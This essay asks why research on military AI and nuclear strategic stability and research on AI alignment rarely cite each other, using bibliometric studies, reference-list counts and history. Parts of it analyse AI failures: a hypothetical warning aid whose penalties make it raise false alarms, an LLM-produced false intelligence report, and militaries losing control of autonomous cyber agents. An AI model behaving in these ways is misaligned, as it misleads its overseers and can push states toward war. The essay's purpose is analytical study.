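# Why research on military AI and strategic stability and research on AI alignment rarely cite each other

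## What does each of the two fields study?

Research on military AI and strategic stability and research on AI alignment both concern how AI could cause an unintended catastrophe, and a single accident could fall within the subject of both. Stability research is part of security studies and concerns how weapons, military doctrine and, more recently, military AI affect the risk of war between states, especially those with nuclear weapons. Alignment research is technical work, mostly within computer science, on making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend.

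In a hypothetical crisis between two nuclear-armed states over a strait, one holds a long-planned exercise and moves mobile missiles out of their garrisons. The other uses an AI system to estimate the chance of attack from satellite images, radar tracks and intercepted messages. The system classifies the exercise as preparation for a launch. A duty officer passes the warning up the chain of command, and the head of government has perhaps ten minutes to decide how to respond.

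Parts of this have happened. The Soviet Union may have put some of its nuclear forces on alert during the NATO exercise Able Archer 83 in November 1983, according to Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*. Early-warning systems already use semi-automated tools to detect and track possible launches, according to Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, and AI could change how officers process, check and present what those tools detect. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated through the US military that falsely placed components of a nuclear weapons programme aboard a Chinese ship in the Middle East. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a large language model to produce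 the report, writes Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*. The story rests on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), and it concerns an intelligence desk, not a missile-warning centre.

A stability researcher looking at the strait would start with the states and the people in command. The researcher would ask whether the exercising side gave notice, how long the other side can wait before it risks losing its own missiles, and whether that side would appear to be preparing an attack if it raised its alert level. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), worries about shorter decision times, algorithm-generated menus of options, and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. Slovic and Lin (2026),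 in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add the flood of information that can overwhelm leaders in a crisis.

An alignment researcher would study the aid itself. They would ask what its training rewarded and whether the training data included exercises held during a crisis. If it did not, the strait may present a distribution shift, meaning that the conditions of use differ from those of training. They would also ask whether an attack follows in about 70 per cent of the cases where the aid puts the chance of attack at 70 per cent, and whether the operators can correct the aid while it runs.

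Some alignment researchers would say that part of this case falls outside their field. If the aid erred because the images were ambiguous, many in the field would call that a reliability problem. The error is an alignment problem if the aid did well on the measure its designers gave it and the measure was wrong.

### Stability research

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race to build up its nuclear forces. Kurita's *Revisiting Strategic Stability* gives the same two conditions, which specialists call crisis stability and arms-race stability. Acton, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, reports that people also use "strategic stability" more loosely to mean the absence of armed conflict between nuclear powers, or harmonious relations in general. He blames these different uses for a good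 deal of misunderstanding.

The logic of crisis stability comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. If one side's weapons can destroy the other's on the ground, striking first brings an advantage, and each side knows that the other knows this. A state that would rather not fight may then strike because waiting looks worse. Schelling claimed that this pressure could turn an already bad crisis into war, not that it was the main cause of nuclear war.

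Acton's examples show milder forms of the same pressure. In August 1978, two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American east coast, and the United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases and dispersed the aircraft. Dispersal protects bombers, but it can also look like the start of an attack. Over years, the same fear of being caught unprepared produces arms racing. Every nuclear-armed state has built road-mobile missiles or missile submarines, probably in large part because they are hard for an enemy to find. Acton therefore treats crisis instability and arms-race instability as one phenomenon on two timescales, in which a state changes its forces because it fears that its adversary might use nuclear weapons first.

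He also criticizes Cold War analysts for modelling what they could measure, such as the hardness of silos and the accuracy of missiles, while tending to leave out misperception, bad advice and poor communication. An AI warning aid mainly affects the factors they left out.

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the adversary expect to lose more than it would gain. A state can threaten to punish an attacker, or it can make the attack less likely to succeed. NATO does both in the Baltic states. Its troops there make a quick seizure harder, and its pledge of collective defence carries the threat of a much larger war. Between nuclear powers, deterrence usually rests on a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. In every case deterrence depends on what the adversary believes, so a threat that it misreads or doubts may not deter it.

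In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe and provoke a response. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, uses the British and German navies before the First World War as an example. Britain needed a large fleet to protect its shipping lanes, but a fleet that large could also raid German trade and cut off German colonies. When Germany built its own fleet, the British foreign secretary thought it was meant for use against Britain. In Jervis's view he was half right, but the British often overlooked how their own fleet looked to Germany.

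Jervis uses two games to show when such a situation turns dangerous. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does best by exploiting a cooperative partner, so a single round ends in mutual defection. In the Stag Hunt, each player likes mutual cooperation best, exploiting the other second, mutual defection third and being exploited least. Fear alone can still lead both players to defect, though neither wants that outcome. If the four outcomes have the illustrative values 4, 3, 2 and 1, and *q* is the chance that the other side cooperates, then cooperating is worth 4*q* + (1 − *q*) and defecting is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*). Cooperating is therefore the better choice when *q* is above one half. If being exploited means losing one's nuclear forces, and its value falls to −10, *q* must be above 12/13, or about 92 per cent. This illustrates Jervis's point that a more vulnerable side needs more trust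 in the other before it can show restraint. A false warning in the strait lowers *q* when the threshold is highest.

Arms control is cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. In their classic 1961 statement, reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), Schelling and Morton Halperin wrote that military relations with an opponent involve "strong elements of mutual interest" as well as conflict. Arms control need not mean fewer weapons, as *The Future of Arms Control* also notes. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted defences, so that each superpower stayed open to retaliation and had less reason to fear a disarming first strike. In November 2024 presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in the decision to launch nuclear weapons, as Shanahan recounts in *Artificial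 Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). For the crisis in the strait, the most useful measure might be a modest rule that each side announces its exercises in advance.

Researchers in this field are political scientists, historians, physicists and former officers and officials. They work at universities and at institutes such as the RAND Corporation in the United States and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) is typical. A professor of political science, a think-tank fellow and a defence analyst wrote it with funding from the Carnegie Corporation and the US Air Force's research office, among others. It cites journals such as *International Security* and the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, and reports from RAND, SIPRI and Chatham House. Researchers publish shorter pieces in *Arms Control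 Today*, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* or *War on the Rocks*, which is written for policymakers and military leaders. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) appeared in *War on the Rocks* and revisited an argument the pair had made there two years before.

### Alignment research

Developers train a modern AI system by choosing a training objective rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. The objective is a number that measures how well the system is doing, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal settings to improve it. The developers' intentions therefore shape the system's behaviour only to the extent that the number captures them.

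Suppose the designers of the warning aid set a penalty *M* for every attack it misses and a smaller penalty *F* for every false alarm. If the sensor data imply a probability *p* that an attack is under way, the average penalty is *pM* for staying silent and (1 − *p*)*F* for raising the alarm. The aid therefore minimises the average penalty by raising the alarm whenever *p* exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). If *M* is 999 times *F*, that threshold is one in a thousand, so an aid that met this objective perfectly would raise the alarm at things that are almost certainly harmless. Its designers wanted warning of attacks without a push towards war, but they included only part of that in the objective. This would be a specification failure, meaning that the aid does what its stated objective requires and not what its designers meant.

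No fixed *F* would be right, either, because a false alarm does little harm in a quiet year but could be catastrophic in a crisis, depending on how leaders react and what the other side sees them do. Machine learning offers no way to calculate *F*, but stability researchers study the factors it depends on.

For tasks that nobody can score with a formula, such as writing a fair summary of the evidence, developers often use human judgement as the objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the main system to produce outputs that the second model rates highly. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini 2025) explains that the method is useful because people can often recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one. However, what raters prefer can differ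 from what developers want. If raters prefer confident prose, for example, the system learns to sound confident.

Supervision also breaks down once the supervisor can no longer tell good answers from bad. Research on how to fix this is called scalable oversight. One proposal is debate, in which a system defends its answer against challenges, usually from a copy of itself, and a person who could not have judged the answer alone judges the exchange. To test such methods, researchers choose tasks on which the model is more capable than the supervisor but less capable than an expert, who then checks the result. That check is impossible when no expert exists, so success in these tests is only indirect evidence about those cases, which matter most.

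The two groups therefore mean different things by "human oversight". Kimball and Shanahan mean a person who decides whether to launch. In alignment research, the phrase mostly covers people who shape and correct the system itself, often long before anyone uses it. A decision aid could fully meet the terms of the Biden–Xi agreement and still give the person deciding a bad estimate because it was badly trained.

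Alignment researchers are mostly computer scientists and mathematicians, with some philosophers. Many work at the companies that build the largest models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while others work at universities and small non-profit institutes. They publish at machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, as preprints, on company websites and on the Alignment Forum, an online discussion site where a long post can be as influential as a paper. Their readers are mainly other people who train and test models.

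### Where the borders run

The study of AI in international relations is much wider than stability research. Bode's 2024 *RUSI Journal* review, *AI Technologies and International Relations*, sorts it into four established themes: the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics. Stability research falls under the balance of power. The debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, falls largely under governance and ethics, where lawyers and philosophers ask whether such weapons can comply with the laws of war and whether a machine may decide to kill. Stability researchers study some of the same hardware, but they worry that even a drone that complies with the laws of war could threaten an opponent's mobile missiles and so give that opponent a reason to fire early.

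Bode finds that strategic studies has mostly kept its existing concepts and added AI to them. Much of this work treats technology either as a neutral tool that states use or as a force that develops on its own and that states must adapt to. Neither view gives scholars much reason to look inside an AI system and ask what its training rewarded. Baele, Bukhari and colleagues (2024), in *AI IR*, call the literature Bode reviews thriving but fragmented, so exceptions are likely.

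Alignment is one part of AI safety, which also includes work on deliberate attacks against models and on measuring dangerous abilities. AI governance, the study of the laws, standards and institutions that steer how people build and use AI, overlaps with both alignment and stability research. Governance researchers write about export controls, inspections and treaties as well as tests of models, so they have reason to read work from both fields.

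Researchers disagree about how firm these borders should be. Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that any project aimed at reducing harm from AI counts as AI safety, and they include state warfare among the harms. Under that definition, a study of AI in nuclear command would qualify. They concede that many researchers use the label more narrowly, either for work on catastrophic risks from future systems or for a branch of safety engineering. Their main interest is in work on bias and privacy, which they think the field has wrongly pushed to its margins, but their reason for caring, that a field's borders influence what its members are expected to read, applies here too.

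Public debate sharpens the division between the two fields. Biddle contrasts the Chinese ship with the AI industry's fear of rogue machines and treats that fear as a distraction. This contrast is too simple, because the warning aid with badly chosen penalties is a textbook alignment problem even though it involves no malice.

### What a citation can show

A citation shows that an author knew of a work and thought it worth mentioning, but not that the author agreed with it or read it carefully. Horowitz and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others that helped set the technical agenda of alignment research, for the point that AI tools can learn in ways their designers did not intend. This helps support their judgement that machine learning was not mature enough for nuclear operations, and they devote most of their analysis to older systems that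 follow hand-written rules. A citation database would correctly record a link between the fields, but the alignment paper served mainly as a reason to set aside the machine-learning systems it is about.

A missing citation is harder to interpret. The author may not know the other literature. Someone who has never heard of Jervis, for example, and writes about rival AI companies cutting corners for fear of each other will reinvent the security dilemma. The other work may also be irrelevant, as Schelling's is to a proof about how a neural network behaves. Or the author may have used an idea without crediting it, either because it is so familiar that people no longer name its source, which the sociologist Robert Merton called obliteration by incorporation, or because the author heard it in conversation. Kimball and Jason Pruet of OpenAI sat on a panel about AI in nuclear weapon systems in July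 2026, and whatever either learned there will probably never be cited.

If researchers don't know the other field's work, we would expect them to reinvent its ideas, often repeating mistakes that field corrected long ago. If they borrow without credit, the other field's vocabulary or standard examples tend to appear without a citation. If the two fields work on different problems, we would expect neither. Distinguishing these explanations requires reading the papers, not just counting citations.

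## How far apart are they in the citation record?

Nobody seems to have measured how often stability research and alignment research cite each other. A search of preprints and the wider web found no such study, though it may have missed one whose title doesn't make the subject clear. Several researchers have mapped one of the two fields alone. Galán and Carrasco (2024) charted the literature on machine learning in the military, and *A bibliometric analysis of autonomous weapons and international humanitarian law* covers the legal debate on such weapons. For alignment, the quantitative survey *AI safety* (2020) lists eleven search areas, including reward hacking, safe exploration and distributional shift, but none that concern weapons or war.

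These studies cannot show how far apart the two fields are, because a map built from one field's vocabulary includes work from the other only by accident. The remaining evidence is indirect: a map of research on global catastrophes, some studies of a related split within AI research, a small count of reference lists, and testimony from people who work near the boundary between the two fields.

### Nuclear war on the map of catastrophic risk

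Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring this distance, in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works, for the phrases "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk". The first usually means a risk of death or serious loss on a global scale, and the second a risk of human extinction or something equally permanent. The search covered titles and abstracts, and full texts where OpenAlex had them, and returned 3,437 documents.

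They then grouped the documents by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar when their reference lists overlap. Each shared reference adds 1/*c* to the strength of the link between two documents, where *c* is the number of documents in the collection that cite it. As a hypothetical example, if 400 documents cite Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, two papers that share this reference gain 1/400. If they share a technical report that only four documents cite, they gain 1/4. This weighting prevents a few famous books from creating strong links between documents that have little else in common. An algorithm then looks for clusters, which are groups of documents that are more strongly linked to one another than their overall number of links would predict.

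The team removed unconnected documents, very small clusters and clusters on unrelated subjects, such as the "existential risk" that an illness poses to a patient. This left ten clusters containing 1,105 documents. One cluster is about AI, and others cover climate change, pandemics, governance, food security and the foundations of the field. About a quarter of each year's publications focus on AI. Nuclear war has no cluster, which Jehn and colleagues call "especially striking" given how long people have studied it. They contrast this with the United Nations digital library, where an earlier study found that 69 per cent of mentions of existential hazards concerned nuclear war.

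They report that most nuclear-war research has no bibliometric connection to the rest of the collection, with three exceptions. One paper argues that nuclear war qualifies as a global catastrophic risk, and another argues that the COVID-19 pandemic should prompt more spending on preventing nuclear war. The third estimates that 100 warheads are enough for any country's deterrent. Only the third touches on the central subject of stability research, and a stability researcher would want to know how many of the 100 would survive a first strike. They found no document that treated war between great powers as a global catastrophic risk, but the AI cluster includes a 2022 paper on military AI by Matthijs Maas and others.

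This result may partly reflect the search terms rather than a divide between the fields. The term "existential risk" dates from 2002 and "global catastrophic risk" from 2008. By then, deterrence scholars had been writing in their own vocabulary for half a century. Jervis's 1978 article on the security dilemma predates both terms, and an article published this year on missile alert levels is more likely to mention escalation or first-strike incentives. A search for "existential risk" therefore finds the few nuclear scholars who have adopted another community's language and misses most of the others. Jehn and colleagues set out to map the people who use the terms, and they suggest that nuclear-war research is missing because it was a distinct subject long before the terms existed.

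Even if a deterrence article uses the phrase, its references may be to Schelling, Jervis and studies of missile accuracy. If it shares none of them with the main group, the method discards it as unconnected. Roughly half of the documents were unconnected, some because OpenAlex had faulty reference lists for them. The team looked through the discarded documents by hand and discussed those it thought relevant, but the clusters don't include any of them.

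Coupling also differs from citation. Suppose the collection included the report by Horowitz and colleagues, which cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, along with several hundred alignment papers that cite the same work. The report would gain 1/*c* from each of the *c* − 1 other documents that cite it, so this reference would add less than one to the report's total. The team dropped documents whose total was below two, so if the report shared no other references with the collection, it would disappear from the map even though it cites a founding paper of alignment research.

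The search undercounts alignment research too. Much of the AI cluster consists of arguments about whether advanced AI threatens humanity, and an alignment paper on training methods is unlikely to contain the search phrase. Many alignment researchers also publish on the Alignment Forum, which scholarly catalogues do not index. Jehn and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to collect alignment research that found only a small fraction of it in academic outlets.

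The map therefore supports a narrower claim. Researchers who write about existential risk pay a great deal of attention to AI and very little to nuclear war, and they mostly don't draw on the same literature as nuclear specialists. We would expect this pattern if alignment and stability research rarely cited each other, but also if they occasionally cited each other in documents that never mention existential risk.

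### The split between AI safety and AI ethics

Researchers have studied the divide between AI ethics and AI safety much more closely than the one between military AI and alignment research. AI ethics here means research on harms such as biased decisions, loss of privacy and lack of accountability. The dispute between the two fields is public and often bitter.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing and responsible AI. They filtered these by safety and ethics keywords and then with a language model, leaving 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classed papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the remaining 609 as mixed. They then examined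 co-authorship among authors with more than one paper.

They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations joined authors from the same community. When they reassigned the labels at random, they did not get a similar figure. They also found that a chain of five co-authorships could connect 16.9 per cent of pairs of safety and ethics authors, compared with 21.5 per cent with random labels.

Some of Roytburg and Miller's other results are weaker than they look. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between the two communities, which they take as a sign that the exchange depends on a few brokers. But the figure is still 52.9 per cent when the labels are shuffled, so most of the concentration comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few people have very many co-authors, and has little to do with safety and ethics. In the network, 51 per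 cent of authors carry the mixed label. An author needs only one paper that matches both keyword lists to receive it, so the label shows only slight contact, but a share this large doesn't suggest two completely separate communities.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the titles and abstracts of 1,770 AI ethics papers and 1,780 AI safety papers. The ethics papers came from that field's two main conferences. No conference is devoted to AI safety alone, so the safety papers came from an earlier collection, the websites of 35 laboratories and the work of individual researchers. The two groups had distinct themes, such as injustice in ethics and reinforcement learning in safety, but shared concerns about transparency, flawed benchmarks and weak governance. Their abstracts have grown more alike over time, with safety papers moving towards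 the ethics average. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may have caused part of this by making prose more uniform.

In *What holds AI safety together?*, a group of social science doctoral students presented a co-authorship network of 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. More than 95 per cent of the authors belong to a single connected network. Less than a tenth have worked at more than one institution, but this group makes up over 60 per cent of the quarter of authors who do most to link the others together. The students chose the papers by hand, using sources such as course reading lists and posts on the Alignment Forum, to capture what practitioners regard as the canon. Readers objected that 200 papers was a narrow base and that the choice of canon shaped the result.

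None of these figures measures the distance between alignment and stability research. Roytburg and Miller used twelve conferences, all in computer science, so a political scientist who publishes in *International Security* could not appear in their network. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out papers about particular applications, such as safe AI for electrical grids, and would probably have left out a paper on AI in missile warning too. A stability researcher could enter the 200-paper network only by co-writing a paper that alignment researchers already considered essential.

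None of these researchers counted citations. Writing a paper together takes far more contact than reading one, and two fields can learn from each other for decades without sharing an author. Roytburg and Miller accordingly describe their result as a measure of social and institutional separation. The doctoral students considered using citations but decided against it, partly because counts are hard to compare fairly in a fast-moving field of posts and preprints, and partly because a citation can mean approval or disapproval.

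Similar wording is an even poorer guide here. "Verification" in arms control means checking that a state is keeping an agreement, while in computer science it often means proving that a program meets its specification. Software that compares abstracts could count the shared word as common ground. It could also miss a real overlap, because the two fields often describe the same idea in different words.

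Safety and ethics research are far apart even though they share conferences. Military AI and alignment research have no conference in common, so they are probably even further apart in co-authorship. They may also cite each other less, but that is only a guess, because safety and ethics researchers compete for the same money and the same regulators' attention, and this rivalry may make them avoid citing each other.

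### A count of two reference lists

Reading reference lists gives more direct evidence, but only about the works read. The count below covers two prominent alignment papers published nine years apart. The earlier one, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, has 170 references. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), describes how Google DeepMind intends to make very capable AI safe. For this paper, the count covers only the part of the alphabetical list from the entry for AllenAI to those for OpenAI, about 460 references.

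A reference counts as stability research if its main subject is deterrence, escalation, arms control, nuclear command, or the effect of military AI on the risk of war between states. A separate column lists references on related subjects, so readers can apply a looser rule.

| Alignment work | References examined | Stability research | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | All 170 | 0 | 1: an open letter against autonomous weapons |
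| Shah and colleagues | About 460 (AllenAI to OpenAI) | 0 | 4: two papers on races to develop AI, a Human Rights Watch report on "killer robots", a review of how punishment deters crime |

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cites the open letter only to support one line, in a list of related topics, about preventing people from using machine learning to attack others. In 2016 there was little research on AI and nuclear stability to cite, but older literature on deterrence and accidents was available.

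By 2025 the newer literature was also available. The count covers the part of the DeepMind list where Jervis, Halperin, Horowitz and Edward Geist, who wrote a book on AI and nuclear deterrence, would appear, and none of them is there. Schelling would fall outside that part, so the count doesn't show whether he is cited. Scharre appears once, as one of many co-authors of a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI. The only item about nuclear weapons themselves is a 1946 Los Alamos report on whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

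"Racing to the precipice", by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that compete to build AI and can gain speed by neglecting safety. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) cite it too in *AI Alignment*, a long survey of the field, and it appears in the AI cluster that Jehn and colleagues found. Alignment researchers who need a source on racing can therefore cite one from their own circle without reading about arms races between states.

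Two reference lists with no citations to stability research are weak evidence about alignment research in general, and too few to estimate a percentage for the field. If one in every hundred references in papers of this kind went to stability research, a list of 170 would have about an 18 per cent chance of containing none (0.99 to the power of 170), and a list of 460 about a 1 per cent chance. In practice zeros are more common than this calculation suggests, because references come in bunches. A paragraph on arms control may add five at once, so the same number of citations is concentrated in fewer papers.

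The scope of the DeepMind paper also partly explains why it cites no research on strategic stability. The paper divides the risks from AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks arise when several people, organizations or AI systems interact and no change to any one of them would have prevented the harm. A war that begins because two states misread each other fits this description. The paper leaves out structural risks because they often call for new norms or institutions, which an AI developer cannot easily supply. It also leaves out mistakes, in which a system causes harm without knowing that it will. One remedy it lists for mistakes is to avoid using AI where the stakes are extreme. That is sensible advice for anyone buying a missile-warning aid, but the paper gives it in a single clause and doesn't need to cite deterrence theory to support it.

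Allan Dafoe, a co-author of the paper, had co-written a 2021 study of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to place atomic energy under international control. So at least one member of the team knew the history of arms control well, yet the paper cites no stability research in the part examined.

The count covers only citations from alignment papers to stability research. The single citation in the other direction, by Horowitz and colleagues, shows that such citations exist, but not which field cites the other more often.

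A proper study would need a list of stability works and a list of alignment works, each chosen by people in that field and not by keyword. It would count direct citations in both directions and compare the totals with the number expected if authors writing on the dangers of AI chose what to cite without regard to field. This comparison is needed because a small field receives few citations even when nobody is avoiding it. The main obstacle is that much of the material consists of forum posts and think-tank reports, which the large databases handle badly.

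### Works that cite both

Some documents draw on both literatures, and most of them are about policy. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history, strategy or institutions for lessons about governing AI. She searched two citation databases, preprints and the web, then checked the reference lists of the works she found. Some of these works use the central concepts of stability research. For example, one 2022 model combines the security dilemma of nuclear arms races with the economics of patent races.

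Hatz included only works that borrow, so her total of 43 doesn't measure how common borrowing is. She also excluded works that argue for extending existing agreements to AI-enabled weapons or to AI in military decision support, which removes much of what stability researchers write. The remaining works mostly give advice on treaties, agencies, export controls and national strategy. Her review shows ideas passing from nuclear studies into AI governance, but gives little sign that they then reach the people who design training methods.

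Individual bibliographies follow the same pattern. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) cites Geist's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, the article "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" and a history of the American debate in the early 1960s over whether to stop China's nuclear programme. It also cites *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a technical agenda for machine-learning researchers. The workshop proceedings *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cite studies of nuclear escalation and arms control, along with a preprint on how to defeat the watermarks that identify AI-generated images. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) also cites both literatures.

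The size of the gap depends on what counts as alignment research. Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, works on technical safety, so a study that sorted documents by author would find many links between the fields in that paper's bibliography. If the study sorted them by subject, it would classify the paper as governance and exclude those links. The evidence for separation is strongest between technical alignment papers and studies of nuclear deterrence.

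### What people near the border report

*Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) reports that, with few exceptions, researchers on catastrophic risk, among whom it includes those working on AI safety and alignment, had paid "relatively little attention" to how military uses of AI could lead to catastrophe. These researchers had concentrated on future systems with general abilities, which they usually imagined being developed outside the armed forces.

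Maas and colleagues also observe that the same community had closely studied military technology, including the Manhattan Project, scientific secrecy and past arms control agreements, to learn how to manage advanced AI. They point out that these studies "work by analogy" and do not address whether existing or near-term military AI is itself a danger. An author in the bibliographies above may therefore cite a history of arms control as a model for regulating AI laboratories without having thought about what an AI system might do inside a nuclear command post.

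Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, make a similar argument about a narrower subject, the danger of militaries losing control of AI systems that carry out cyberattacks by themselves. They believe that two camps have overlooked this danger, though each has part of what is needed to see it. They argue that AI safety researchers describe loss of control in vague terms and tie it to a future superintelligence, while military AI ethicists worry about physical weapons and about who is responsible for a killing, and say little about loss of control.

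The paper's second camp consists of ethicists rather than deterrence scholars, so the paper is not direct evidence about the gap between alignment and stability research. It does mention stability research, as a single "concrete strand" of work on AI in nuclear command and other strategic weapons, and cites that strand alongside Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

Both diagnoses come from authors who were about to fill the gap they described. Academic papers usually open by saying that others have neglected the subject, and neither team counted anything. But both teams had read widely in the literatures they criticize, and Maas and colleagues were describing a community they knew well. Their account also agrees with what Jehn and colleagues found by a quite different method, but it is three years old and predates much of the writing on AI and nuclear weapons.

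The two teams disagree about the state of the nuclear literature, but they may both be right because they have different systems in mind. In 2023 Maas and colleagues thought that research on how AI might add to nuclear danger was still in its early stages. Two years later Dubber and Lazar called the catastrophic potential of a rogue AI in control of strategic weapons "well understood", noting that states had discussed automatic retaliation since the 1980s. People have long feared giving a machine the power to launch nuclear weapons, and governments have begun to rule it out. Maas and colleagues were also concerned with AI used in, around and against nuclear forces, where it could change what commanders see and how much time they have, even if a person still gives the order.

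## How did the two fields form, and where did they part?

Stability research formed around 1960 among economists and physicists who advised the American government. Alignment research began around 2000 among people who wrote online about machines far more intelligent than humans. Neither field grew out of the other, but several people worked on the problems of both, the earliest of them forty years before alignment research had a name.

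### Wiener's essay of 1960

In May 1960, *Science* published Norbert Wiener's essay *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He wanted to refute the common reassurance that a machine can only do what people have put into it and so stays under their control.

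His main evidence was a program that played checkers. It gave a numerical weight to each feature of a position, such as pieces gained or freedom to move, and chose the move with the highest total. It periodically reviewed its past games and adjusted the weights to fit the ones it had won. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat its programmer. The designers of such a machine no longer follow many of the steps behind its moves. They may work them out eventually, but the machine acts faster than they can think, and people who don't know what it is doing don't know when to switch it off.

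Wiener argues that if people cannot step in before a machine has finished, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want. He imagines a bottle factory that runs for maximum output and makes so many unsaleable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before learning he should have stopped it. He also retells "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

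One page earlier he had applied the same reasoning to nuclear war. He thought it quite possible that learning machines would one day decide when to push the button. They would have to learn from war games, as staff officers do, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might well find a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" and gave up everything else, including national survival.

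Alignment researchers often quote the sentence about purpose. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, does so in *Human Compatible* (2019). They quote the war game less often, though some know it. A post on the discussion site LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, quotes both passages and notes how closely the essay matches the site's discussions of AI risk. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces the idea of existential risk from AI back to the essay but quotes neither passage. It quotes the essay's warnings that machines can outgrow their designers' limitations and may come to dominate people. *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, by a historian of technology, gives more attention to the push-button war.

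Stability scholars seem to use neither passage, judging by the study that opened the recent literature on AI and nuclear war, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War* (Geist and Lohn, 2018). Its short history of AI in the Cold War covers Claude Shannon's hope in 1950 that chess programs would lead to machines for military decisions, and the "doomsday machine" that the strategist Herman Kahn devised to show how not to conduct nuclear strategy, but it does not mention Wiener. Yet Geist and Lohn reach his premise independently. They point out that no data exist from a nuclear exchange, and suggest that simulations and war games might help to fill the gap. Wiener saw a problem with relying on such games, because somebody has to decide how to score them. Geist and Lohn worry more about an enemy who hacks the system, corrupts its training data or feeds it misleading inputs.

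### How arms control became a field

In the 1950s the US Air Force funded both research on nuclear strategy and some of the first working AI programs. It had set up the RAND Corporation after the Second World War to bring science into its planning. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described one of the AI programs in a 1959 RAND report. RAND's strategists, meanwhile, were studying whether American bombers and missiles would survive a surprise attack. Albert Wohlstetter, who worked on the question at RAND, persuaded many of them that the weapons might not survive.

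The strategists' favourite tool was game theory, which the mathematician John von Neumann had developed with the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Wiener thought it a poor guide to real conflict because it has each player prepare for the opponent's best move. He argued that Admiral Nelson won by counting on the inexperience of enemy fleets, and would have fought long, indecisive wars if he had assumed a perfect enemy. In the same year, Thomas Schelling objected in *The Strategy of Conflict* that game theorists had concentrated on games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, whereas two nuclear powers also share an interest in avoiding war. That objection became a foundation of arms control.

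In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Emanuel Adler describes how the idea spread. He calls the people who developed it an epistemic community, a network of experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, tests of valid knowledge, and a policy they want adopted. No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so political leaders had to base their expectations of one on theories and models. This gave influence to the people who could build them.

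These people were strategists at RAND, physicists who had worked on wartime weapons and now advised the president, and professors at Harvard and MIT. They disagreed about a good deal, and Adler describes several factions that allied against rivals. In late 1960 the journal *Daedalus* published their work in a special issue on arms control, and an enlarged edition sold out a printing of 20,000 copies. Schelling and Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* came out in 1961, and members of the group took posts in the Kennedy administration.

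Many American officers found the theory odd. It implied that a country with vulnerable missiles would be quicker to fire them, so vulnerable Soviet missiles endangered the United States. It seemed to follow that the United States should perhaps not aim at those missiles, and should not defend its own cities either, because a defence would weaken Soviet retaliation.
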